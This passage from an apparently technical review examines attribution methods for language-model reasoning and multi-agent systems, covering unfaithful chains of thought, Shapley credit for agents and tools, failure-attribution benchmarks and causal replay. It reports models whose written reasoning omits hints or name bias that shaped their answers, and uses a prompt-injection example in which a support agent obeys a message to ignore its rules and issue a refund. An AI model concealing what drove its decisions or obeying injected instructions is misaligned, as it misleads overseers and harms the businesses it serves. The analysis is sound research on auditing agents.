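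A model's written reasoning can omit corrections as well as hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written step and still reach the right answer without writing a correction.

Attribution can show that a model's stated reasoning never mentions an input that had a large measured effect on its answer. If the input is a hint in the prompt, the simplest test is to run the question many times with the hint and many times without it. The model has to write new reasoning in each run, because keeping its old text can hide indirect effects, as in the earlier example of a birth year and an age. If a hint raises the share of answer B from 20% to 90%, it might appear to raise it by only 5 points when the analyst deletes the hint but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote with it.

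A measured effect of 70 points shows that the written reasoning is incomplete, but not how the hint worked. The model might have chosen B immediately and then produced arguments for it, or the hint might have biased a series of small judgements. Macar and colleagues investigated this with 40 questions for which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a wrong answer at least 10 points more common. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied longer and longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint.

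As Macar and colleagues copied more of the reasoning written with a hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, was also 30% less common in this reasoning. They call it "nudged reasoning" and consider it genuine but biased. The gradual increase does not prove that the reasoning is genuine, because a model that had chosen the hinted answer from the start could also write arguments that become more persuasive as they accumulate.

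A similar pattern appeared in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B read résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name and decided whether to offer an interview. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning. In a regression analysis of eight résumés, the sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of White men. For one résumé, writing that the candidate might be too senior lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 points. The regression does not prove that the sentences carried the bias, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. An auditor who read only the reasoning would find ordinary remarks about experience and seniority, and would have to swap the names and rerun the model to discover that the name affected the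 decision.

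## Measuring what each agent contributed to a joint result

When several agents work on a task, much of what each one reads is text that other agents wrote. A candidate's name might bias one agent's summary of a résumé and affect the hiring decision only through that summary. To measure this influence, an analyst can treat whole agents, their tools or their individual actions as the players, and calculate the same scores for them as for sentences in a prompt.

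Removing an agent disturbs more than removing a sentence does. The remaining agents receive different messages and may respond differently, sometimes by doing the missing agent's work themselves. Order and routing also affect the result. An agent that checks facts before the last figures go into a report has a different effect from one that checks afterwards, so a list of the agents that took part does not fully describe a run. Some teams cannot run without a certain member, such as the agent that assigns tasks.

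One way to measure an agent's contribution is to rerun the whole system with only the chosen agents. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) does this for a system in which agents propose strategies, vote on one another's proposals and share a memory. An agent's score then includes its influence on tasks that another agent carried out. The largest model contributed partly through its votes, while the system saved money by giving tasks to smaller models. Another way is to replace each absent agent with a stand-in so that the team can still run. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a paper on training rewards, uses a fixed baseline policy as the stand-in.

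### One fact and two analysts

Suppose a writer agent needs a fact to answer a question, and either of two analyst agents can supply it. In this run, the writer used only the first analyst's message. Let v be 1 if the team answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The team answers correctly whenever it includes the writer and at least one analyst.

| | Writer | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
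| Shapley values over reruns | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing the actual run | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The Shapley values depend on how often each agent completes the team across the six possible orders of arrival. The writer does so in the four orders where at least one analyst arrives before it. The first analyst does so only in the order writer, first analyst, second analyst. Tracing covers only the material that went into this answer, which came from the writer and the first analyst. The answer needed both, so they share the credit equally.

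Shapley values are useful for dividing credit, as in the earlier example of two archives sharing a fee. Leave-one-out shows whether the team could manage without a particular agent. Tracing shows where the fact in this answer came from, which someone checking a source needs to know, but assigning blame for a failed run requires further evidence.

Shapley values also depend on how many interchangeable agents the team has. If a result needs the writer and any one of k interchangeable analysts, the writer gets k/(k + 1) of the credit and each analyst gets 1/(k(k + 1)). Adding a third analyst raises the writer's score from 2/3 to 3/4 and halves each original analyst's score from 1/6 to 1/12, even if they all work as before. A falling score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has got worse.

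### Tools as players

Tools are easier to remove than agents, because an agent can usually run without one of its tools. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs an agent with different subsets of its tools and values each subset by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the resulting answer and the answer given with all the tools. Like *TokenSHAP*, it first removes each tool on its own, then tests a sample of the other subsets. With eight tools, testing half of the other subsets takes the total to about 130 runs, instead of 256 for every subset.

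Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and tools from a benchmark called API-Bank, including a calculator, a stock-price lookup and a Wikipedia search:

- On nine prompts with three tools, the scores from three repetitions had an average cosine similarity of 0.945, and the expected tool always ranked first.
- After Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm and a hotel-booking service, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts.
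- Removing the top-ranked tool lowered the similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-ranked tool.

The removal result is weak evidence because the method's calculation already includes each single-tool removal, measured the same way. Most of the prompts also had one obvious tool, which a log of tool calls would probably have identified just as well. Horovicz argues that the log is not enough because an agent may call a tool often without needing it.

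Similarity between answers is a poor measure of how much an agent needs a tool, just as it was a poor measure of loan decisions. For the prompt "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98, although GPT-4o-mini can almost certainly work out 33 without it. These high scores probably reflect differences in the wording of the model's answers. Horovicz also acknowledges that the scores do not show the order in which the agent called the tools or how their importance changes over a conversation.

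### Removing an agent's stored output

In *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, Slany, Amling and colleagues studied a system for financial auditors. Its agents store their results in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). GPT-4o-mini then retrieves the relevant results and writes an answer from them. In the test case, one agent predicted a company's stock return from economic indicators, and another predicted the average return in the company's sector. Each stored its prediction with a list of the indicators that mattered most.

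Slany and colleagues score an agent by deleting its stored results from the text that GPT-4o-mini reads, having the model write the answer again, and subtracting the similarity of the two answers from 1. This is leave-one-out applied to the last model's prompt. The score measures how much the wording of the answer depended on the agent's results, but not what would have happened if the agent had never run, since nothing else in the system responds to the deletion.

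Slany and colleagues tested this on 100 companies and five tasks, three of which compared the company with its sector. As expected, deleting results that were relevant to the task raised the scores. However, the scores did not add up to the effect of deleting everything, and the sector agent generally scored lower than the company agent. They suggest that the wording of the task and overlap between the agents' results may distort the scores. The study had no independent measure of how much each agent had contributed.

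A small example in the paper shows another weakness. A literature search stored a researcher's name, the title of a publication and its subject area. When the name was deleted, the answer still described the publication but didn't say who wrote it. This lowered similarity by only 0.05, while deleting the title lowered it by 0.40. The name makes up very little of the text, but an auditor might care a great deal if it were missing.

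### Extreme events in simulated societies

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, treated single actions as players. They used three simulations in which language models play people:

| Simulation | Agents | Average steps | Risk that v measures | Replacement for a removed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10 | 33.8 | Instability of inflation | Work, and spend 80% |
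| Stock market | 10 | 27.2 | Instability of returns | Hold |
| Social network | 20 | 20.6 | Spread of opinions | Do nothing |

An extreme event occurs when the risk crosses a threshold that experts chose. Tang and colleagues replay the run with some actions replaced and measure the risk again. An average run has several hundred actions, so they estimate Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the actions. In smaller runs with 20 actions, where they could also calculate exact values, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores was usually above 0.99.

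The replay updates prices and other conditions, but the agents do not make new decisions. If one agent's sale frightened another into selling, the second agent still sells in the replay after the analyst removes the first sale. The analyst therefore credits the first agent for its effect on the market but not for its effect on the second agent's decision. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues traced extreme events in the market and the social network mostly to actions just before the event. Early actions that worked by influencing other agents' choices would be hard to detect with this kind of replay.

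To validate the Shapley scores, they deleted the three or ten highest-scoring actions and measured how far the risk fell. They compared the Shapley scores with random scores, two methods that ask a language model for scores, and a trained tracing model. Across five language models and three simulations, the Shapley scores gave the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in the stock market simulation, for example, deleting the top ten actions reduced the risk by 56%, compared with 41% for the next best method.

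The test favours the Shapley method because it replaces actions in the same way as the Shapley calculation. In the economy run by Qwen-Plus, deleting the three actions that the Shapley method scored highest raised the risk by 32% instead of lowering it, although every other method did worse. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have identical market results for deleting three actions under all five methods, which looks like a copying error.

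Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small group of agents typically drives extreme events. They add up each agent's scores and calculate the Gini coefficient of their absolute values, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent contributes everything. The average coefficients were 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. But random scores from a normal distribution centred on zero would give a little under 0.4. The evidence for a dominant minority is therefore reasonable in the economy, weaker in the market and absent in the social network.

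### Tracing who supplied what

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns by working from the log of a single run:

1. List the points in the final output that earn marks under a scoring guide.
2. Have a language model trace each point back through the messages it came from, and record which agent made each link.
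3. Find the smallest groups of agents whose links are enough to produce each point.
4. Let v give a team the marks for every point that it can produce, and calculate Shapley values from v.

In a medical example, a correct diagnosis earns 10 marks and a correct prescription earns 20. Agent A extracts the patient's details and symptoms. Agent B uses them to diagnose the patient and work out the dose, while agent C makes the same diagnosis directly from the original conversation. Agent D writes the prescription. Either C alone or A and B together can produce the diagnosis, so C gets 6.67 marks and A and B get 1.67 each. The prescription needs A, B and D, so they get 6.67 each. In total, A and B get 8.33 marks each, and C and D get 6.67 each.

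Jiang and colleagues prove that these scores equal the classical Shapley values under three conditions. First, whether the team earns each mark must depend only on which agents take part. Second, the log must show every way of earning it. Third, no message may hide or override another, or have an effect that depends on the order of messages. Under these conditions, the value function from the log is the one reruns would produce, and the scores match because both methods apply the same formula to it.

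In the example of the writer and two analysts, the scores from tracing can depend on whether the second analyst stated the fact. If it stayed silent, the log doesn't show that it could have supplied the fact, and tracing gives the writer 1/2, the first analyst 1/2 and the second analyst 0. If it did state the fact, Jiang and colleagues' method, which groups messages with the same meaning, may record its message as an alternative source. The scores would then be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as with reruns, even though the writer used only the first analyst's message.

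The method was compared with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked separately, and the system then combined their answers. The error below is the total difference from the exact scores, in marks.

| Method | Rank correlation | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| A model estimates each agent's share | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
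| Tracing | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

Tracing used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation because it examined one team instead of all seven possible teams. With four agents, the reduction rose to 93.3%, but the rank correlation fell to 0.665. The experiment was designed to meet the theorem's conditions, so these figures do not measure how well tracing works when agents respond to one another, which is also when reruns are most problematic. Jiang and colleagues also excluded scoring items on which the marking model gave inconsistent marks. In a sample of 206 items, its marks were inconsistent for at least one team on 22% of them.

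### Relying on a model to judge the links

The accuracy of tracing depends on the model that reads the log. In one case, agent A wrote that a patient's ulcers should raise strong suspicion of leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection, and agent B gave leishmaniasis as the diagnosis. Either statement alone was enough to earn the 7 marks, but the model recorded only A's, so A got all 7 and B got none, when each should have got 3.5.

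Jiang and colleagues checked 160 of the recorded links by deleting the source material and running the receiving agent again. The point attributed to that material appeared in 96% of the original runs and 2% of the runs without it. When they instead reworded the material without changing its meaning, the point still appeared in 96% of runs, so the drop was not caused by editing alone. By their criteria, the test confirmed 149 of the 160 links. This is good evidence that most of the recorded links were real. But the test did not look for missing links, so it would not have caught the error about leishmaniasis.

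Repeating the tracing with four other models produced graphs very different from Gemini 2.5 Pro's, with between 6% and 55% of the links in common. The rankings of the agents were much more similar, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. The ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than any particular link, and anyone who wants to rely on a link can check it with a replay.

### Small contributions and large failures

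An agent that contributes little can still do a lot of damage. Jiang and colleagues studied this in four workflows, covering meeting summaries, calculations from tables, legal rules and medical safety. Each workflow had five agents and 50 cases. They inserted false content into one agent's work at a time, or removed the agent, and measured how far the final score fell. The average rank correlation between these falls and the traced contributions was 0.61 for mild errors, 0.87 for moderate and severe ones, and 0.81 for removal. But in every workflow, one of the five agents only passed the text along and scored zero on all of these measures, which makes high correlations easier to achieve.

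In the medical-safety workflow, an agent's traced contribution differed widely from the effect of removing it. The agent that recommended what to do next had 22% of the traced contribution, but its removal accounted for 78% of the total fall in the score when the agents were removed one at a time. The agent that supplied the facts had 39% of the contribution but accounted for only 15% of the fall, and the agent that assessed the risk had 38% of the contribution but accounted for only 5% of the fall.

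The gap was larger still in a workflow whose last agent merged and formatted the others' work. This agent added almost no new content, so its contribution was low, but when Jiang and colleagues sabotaged it, the final score dropped sharply. They see this as a sign of a badly balanced workflow, but one should expect the same result from any agent that handles all the others' work last. A low contribution score may be a reason to consider dropping such an agent, but while it stays in the system, its output needs as much checking as any other agent's.

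### Scores and the agents' reasoning

*Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages a portfolio of cryptocurrencies with three agents, which read market prices, blockchain activity, and economic news and sentiment. Every day, each agent proposes a portfolio, each pair of agents debates and proposes another, and a further model draws on these six to propose a seventh. The system calculates Shapley values from the past performance of the seven portfolios and uses them to help decide how much weight each agent gets.

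Even as a measure of performance, these scores depend heavily on the system's convention of giving a team with no agents a value of 0. The table below shows how the scores change if that value is instead 1.14, the Sharpe ratio (return divided by volatility) of holding all the currencies equally. It uses the average Sharpe ratios that Pei and colleagues report for each team over the whole period. Their own value function also includes the average return and gives recent days more weight.

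| Agent | Shapley value, starting from 0 | Shapley value, starting from 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Blockchain activity | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Economy and sentiment | 0.17 | −0.21 |

Adding the economy agent lowered the Sharpe ratio of every team that already had a member. Its score in the first column is positive only because its own portfolio's ratio of 0.83 exceeds the 0 assigned to a team with no members. Holding all the assets in equal amounts would have done better.

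Pei and colleagues write that the Shapley calculation makes "the reasoning trace causally (not merely rhetorically) linked to the decision". The weights do affect the decision, because the system multiplies each agent's proposed portfolio by its weight. But the calculation uses the portfolios' returns, not the agents' written reasoning. If an agent had given a different argument for the same portfolios, and the other agents had responded in the same way, every score would be the same.

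The timing also counts against the claim, because the scores come from returns on earlier days and today's reasoning cannot affect today's score. Pei and colleagues describe them as "historical attribution scores, not current-period performance contributions". They also report that their credit-assignment method improved on equal weights when they replaced the language models with rule-based specialists. Those specialists can receive the same kind of score even though they have no written reasoning to explain.

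In replays of the same proposals, the investment system's full weighting method raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.37 with equal weights to 1.51. This is evidence that the weights were useful over that period, but the same improvement could have occurred even if every agent's stated reasons were rationalisations.

An analyst could test whether an argument mattered by extending Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method to the whole team. If the economy agent writes that falling interest rates favour Bitcoin, the analyst would resample its reasoning without that sentence, let the other agents respond to each new proposal, and check whether the final portfolio holds less Bitcoin.

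## Finding the step that made an agent run fail

Suppose a customer-support agent receives a message containing an instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Shah uses this example to show why blame is hard to assign. The tool call issued the refund, but it only carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier.

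A developer fixing this agent could reduce each of many runs to a few summary features and check which features are associated with failure. The developer could also read a run's trace, the log of its messages, tool calls and results. A third option is to change a step, rerun the agent from there and see whether it still fails.

### Attribution over summary features

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, conclude that attribution methods such as SHAP "cannot be applied reliably to diagnose execution-level failures" in agents. Their experiment tested something narrower:

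1. OpenAI's o4-mini worked through 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking and cancelling flights, from a benchmark called τ-bench.
2. GPT-5 read each trace, without access to the outcome, and recorded whether the agent had violated each of six rules. One rule was to keep a consistent record of the state of the task.
3. Chaduvula and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the six yes/no labels.
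4. They used SHAP to score the labels.

These scores explain the logistic regression, a surrogate model, rather than the agent. Chaduvula and colleagues did not measure how removing messages or tool results from o4-mini's input changed its output. The six labels also describe whole runs, so a method that uses only the labels could not find the faulty step. The experiment did not test whether attribution over the agent's own inputs could find it.

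For comparison, they applied attribution to two small classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and other work. The word rankings stayed fairly stable when the inputs changed slightly, with rank correlations of 0.86 for one classifier and 0.61 for the other. Neither was a large language model, and a stable ranking can still be unfaithful.

The SHAP ranking of the six rules is easy to misread because it uses average absolute scores, which don't show the direction of each effect. Staying aligned with the user's intent ranked first at 0.473, followed by state tracking at 0.422 and correct tool calls at 0.415. But GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool calls in 45% of the successful runs and only 32% of the failed ones, so a developer who started by fixing them might gain nothing.

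The scores also depend on how common each violation is. For a yes/no feature in a linear model, the average absolute SHAP value is

|w| × 2p(1 − p)

where w is the feature's weight and p is the share of runs with the violation, provided that the baseline is the average over the same runs. GPT-5 flagged intent in 50% of runs and state tracking in 32%. Working backwards gives weights of about 0.95 for intent and 0.97 for state tracking. Intent therefore ranks first because its violations were more common, even though a state-tracking violation changes the prediction slightly more.

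The study's main result about the agent also comes from state tracking. State-tracking violations were 2.7 times as common in failed runs (53%) as in successful ones (19%). Runs with a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, against 73.5% for the others. Chaduvula and colleagues write that this inconsistency "reduces success probability by 49%", but the figure is a correlation, and they describe the evidence as primarily correlational in their limitations section. A difficult task could cause both the violation and the failure. Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for the six rules examined.

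The counts are inconsistent. All the percentages for the airline tasks fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's table of results lists 28 and 22. If three of the 31 successes were really failures, violations would still be more common in failed runs, by a factor of between 2.1 and 5.5 depending on which three. The figure of 2.7 is therefore uncertain.

A second benchmark, of 33 web tasks, offers much weaker evidence. GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues call such mistakes "sparse but decisive", but even if the flags were unrelated to whether a run failed, both successful runs would go unflagged 29% of the time.

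They recommend reading traces instead and report that this consistently locates breakdowns. However, unlike several benchmarks, they did not check the locations against known faulty steps.

### Reading the trace

In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Its early results were poor. Shah puts the best accuracy at finding the step at about 14%. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, list these figures for GPT-4o:

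| How GPT-4o read the trace | Algorithm-generated teams | Hand-crafted teams |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Random choice of step | 19.1% | 4.2% |

For the algorithm-generated teams, whose traces are short, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at finding the step that caused the failure. It was much better at naming the responsible agent, with 51% to 53% accuracy when it read the whole trace at once.

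Part of the difficulty was that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably identify the cause of failure from the log in at least 21% of Who&When cases. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems and includes the prompts, messages and tool results that each agent received. A language model that could search the full trace found the faulty step 30% of the time and the responsible agent 66% of the time, compared with 17% and 54% when it saw only the agents' outputs.

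In these tests, the model was also given the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell to 26%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents. Accuracy was 8% when the faulty step was in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later search returns nothing, and the search then looks like the mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this problem "downstream contamination". Its method scores every step for signs of error, then uses attention patterns to shift some of the blame from later steps to the earlier ones they drew on.

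### What counts as the faulty step

The benchmarks define the failure step differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give Who&When's definition as the earliest step whose correction alone would have changed the outcome. TraceElephant instead marks the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 3, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 5. The failure step is step 3 under Who&When's definition, since correcting it would have saved the run, but step 5 under TraceElephant's, because the checker could have saved the run until then.

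People disagree even when they use the same definition. In TraceElephant, agreement between the annotators' first, independent labels was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some failures have no faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looks for decisive actions in τ-bench, which grades a run by the final state of a database. An action is decisive if, after it, the correct actions can no longer produce the required state. A check of every point in each run found such an action in only 39 of 257 failures. In the others, the agent had left something undone, but a method that must always name a step would still name one.

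Researchers can get more reliable labels by inserting the fault themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) exactly replays the beginning of a successful run and then injects one failure, which has produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. *AgenTracer* (2025) combines fault injection with replay to label training data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this data beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

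Planted faults can leave clues that make the test too easy. In one benchmark that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined, the agent's written reasoning stops after the injected error. Picking the last step that contains reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time, without any understanding of the task. The paper suggests also reporting accuracy on only the runs where such a clue gives the wrong answer.

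### One action with several sources

A single action can have more than one explanation. If an airline agent cancels a reservation, the decision may come from the company's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. Liu and colleagues argue that attribution must depend on which of these the auditor is asking about, and call this query-conditioned attribution. Their benchmark has 1,396 questions about policies, the origin of particular values, the spread of failures and unsafe behaviour.

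Their method uses small open models instead of the one that ran the agent:

1. Describe an alternative action that lacks the detail in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number.
2. Give a small model the trace, and use gradients to measure how strongly each token affects its preference for the real action over the alternative.
3. Give more weight to tokens related to the question, and add up the scores for each step.
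4. Repeat with two other small models. If all three rank the same step first, choose it. Otherwise, have another language model choose from their top candidates.

The method found the annotated source for 64.5% of 1,041 test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that read the traces directly. The rankings also depended on the question. When the researchers asked about a different aspect of the same action, the original source dropped sharply. On Who&When, the method reached 23.8% for algorithm-generated teams and 15.5% for hand-crafted ones. This is a clear improvement on the early results, although 23.8% is less than five points above random choice.

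The gradients come from models that never took the action, so they can't show what the agent's own model relied on. Liu and colleagues describe the result as the historical basis of an action in the visible trace, which they distinguish from causal attribution of the model's internal computation. An auditor can use the result to find where a reservation number came from, but would have to change that source and rerun the agent to learn whether the action depended on it.

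### Running the agent again from one step

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of how agents spend resources, treat replay as stronger causal evidence than tracing the flow of information. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, works as follows:

1. Choose a step and restore what the agent had at that point, including its instructions, tool descriptions and message history. All earlier actions stay as they were.
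2. Have the same model choose that step's action again.
3. Let the run continue to the end, with the model making every later decision afresh.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run, with a confidence interval for the difference.

The tool can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model.

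An early step can look guilty even if it did nothing wrong. Suppose the support agent decides to issue the refund 30% of the time when it reads the malicious message, and always carries out its decision. Resampling each step would give these results:

| Step resampled | Runs that end in a refund | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| Deciding to refund | 30% | −70 points |
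| Calling the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Resampling the order lookup also makes the agent decide again, so the lookup appears to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here it picks the decision, the last step where choosing again could have prevented the refund.

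The rule's answer can depend on the number of reruns. If the agent had a 10% chance of stopping when it reached the refund tool, typically about two of 20 reruns would avoid the refund, which might be too few to rule out an effect of zero. With 200 reruns the effect would be clear, and the rule would pick the tool call instead. It is therefore worth reporting the effect of every step as well as the step the rule picks.

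The rule also does not explain why the agent made the decision. To test the malicious instruction, the developer can delete it from the history and rerun the agent, but should compare the results with reruns from the unedited history. If deleting the instruction reduces refunds to zero, its effect is 30 percentage points rather than 100, because 70% of the unedited reruns also avoid the refund.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) also resamples runs from intermediate points. It measures the value of continuing from each point and examines what people's labels of the first mistake capture.

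### When two steps cause a failure together

Resampling single steps gives misleading totals when a failure needs two mistakes. Causal Agent Replay can treat the steps as players and calculate Shapley values, as in the earlier methods for scoring members of a team. A step in the coalition keeps its original action, and the model chooses the others again:

v(S) = probability of a bad outcome when only the steps in S keep their original actions

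Shah tested this on a simulated run of three steps that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total effect is 0.91, which implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The probability of a bad outcome is then 0.09 with neither step held, 0.30 with one held and 1 with both. Each step's exact Shapley value is

½ [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

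The tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for the third. Resampling one step at a time would give 0.70 for the later mistake and 0.91 for the earlier one, because resampling the earlier step also resamples the later one. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the later mistake, although the failure required both.

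In another simulated run, where only the middle step mattered, the rule found it. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are simple and known, but not how often the tool finds the right step in real runs. Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools that return reproducible results, and tools with real side effects are out of scope. Rerunning a step that sends a payment, for example, could send a second one.

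Real runs may also make the coalitions less meaningful. If a rerun keeps the original refund call but lets the model decide again whether to refund, the agent will sometimes decide against the refund and issue it anyway.

TraceElephant provides some evidence from real systems. Chen, Wang and colleagues had a language model propose faulty steps, then rerun the system from those points with changes to test its guesses. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from 67 to 73 of the 220 runs, a gain that could be due to chance. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method covers only three steps after each change, so it could miss later effects. The benchmark also scores answers against annotators' judgements, so a correct answer found by replay would count as a mistake if the annotators had chosen a different step.

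### Whether the replay matches the original run

A replay is good evidence only if it restores the situation in which the agent acted. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested replay in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They saved the environment's state at 24 points, restored it, and continued the run with a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored states passed an exact check against the saved ones, but the continuation differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

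The saved state left out the position of the random number generator, so the restored runs had different tool failures from the original run. Five copies of each state agreed with one another at all 24 points because they all restarted the generator from the same place, so the problem showed up only when a copy was compared with the original run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the generator's position, every difference disappeared.

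None of these differences changed the final result, because the script retried each tool until it worked. A language model might give up or try something else after a failure, but the experiment did not measure that.

Hosted language models add randomness that a developer may be unable to control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one hosted model with the same seed, a number meant to fix the random choices. They could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 calls. With a hosted model, a developer would need to rerun the system many times with the change and many times without it, and check that the unchanged reruns behave like the live system.

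They want anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history to test that claim by rerunning the agent, and to report how closely the replay matches the original run. They accept a less demanding method of estimating causes if someone has validated it against such reruns. They say existing replay tools, including Shah's, do not report a measured match. This standard is sensible when a developer will use the claim to decide what to change, but it requires a lot of work from someone who only wants a first guess about where to look.

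### Checking predicted effects against reruns

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *TRACER* how to validate an estimate that takes less compute. They studied a data-analysis agent at an e-commerce company that shortens old tool results to save space in its prompt. If it cuts something it needs later, it has to call the tool again. They trained a small model to predict how much shortening each result adds in repeated calls and tokens.

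To check the predictions, they saved the agent's state and ran it forward twice, once with the planned cuts and once with a single tool result kept in full. They repeated each pair three times and averaged the difference in cost. Across three ways of shortening text, the predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66, and 84% of the predictions had the right direction. The three tool results with the largest predicted effects overlapped by 82% with the three that had the largest measured effects. A typical task has five to ten tool calls, so choosing three at random would give an overlap of 30% to 60%.

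The predictions are therefore useful for deciding which results to keep, and they take much less computation than rerunning the agent for every tool. Lin and colleagues do not claim a formal causal guarantee for their model, and the test measured extra cost rather than task failure. A developer could use the same design to predict which steps cause failures, with success or failure as the outcome, and resample some of the steps to check the predictions.

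## What case studies can and cannot establish

Lin and colleagues compared many predictions with reruns. Many papers on agent systems instead support their explanations with a case study, a close examination of one or a few outputs or runs, often with a SHAP chart or the agents' messages. For instance, *TradingAgents* (2024) prints a team's full log for a single trading day to illustrate how explainable the system is.

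### Two case studies from 2026

Shi, Shugg and colleagues (2026), in *PHO-Agents*, describe a system that predicts medical outcomes:

1. A neural network estimates the risk from the patient's records, and SHAP picks out the three measurements that contributed most.
2. One agent writes a summary of the patient that includes the network's estimate and those three measurements. Another finds relevant research and guidelines.
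3. Two "doctor" agents assess the patient from this material, and a leader agent guides them to a consensus.
4. A logistic regression combines the network's estimate with the agents' estimate.

Shi and colleagues' case study is an older woman receiving immunotherapy for cancer. The network estimated her risk of an immune-related side effect at 0.862. The top three measurements were the haemoglobin in her red blood cells, creatinine and a liver enzyme called AST. One doctor agent stressed her low haemoglobin and high AST, and the other stressed AST and several other results. The final risk estimate was 0.878. Shi and colleagues write that the system provided "a transparent reasoning trail".

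The case shows that the system runs from start to finish and can produce a medically sensible account. But the agents' agreement with SHAP is weak evidence, because the summary they read had already named the three measurements. The SHAP scores also explain the network, not the agents. The rise of 0.016 does not measure the effect of the discussion, because the regression rescales both estimates.

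Pei and colleagues present two cases from their cryptocurrency system as "full-chain explainability". In a falling market, the system moved money into cash. In a rising market, it gave more authority to the agent that reads market prices and bought more of the assets that were gaining value. For each decision, the system records the inputs, the agents' portfolios, their Shapley credits, the blending of portfolios, the effect of risk rules and the final allocation. Like the Shapley credits, this record shows how the system calculated a portfolio, but not why an agent proposed one.

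The move into cash also has more than one possible explanation. One of the risk rules sells holdings when the market is falling and the portfolio is below its peak. If the system's market score is −0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the portfolio is 15% below its peak, this rule alone turns about 15% of the holdings into cash, whatever the agents wrote. To check how much of the move the rules explain, a reader needs the record of their effects as well as the agents' messages.

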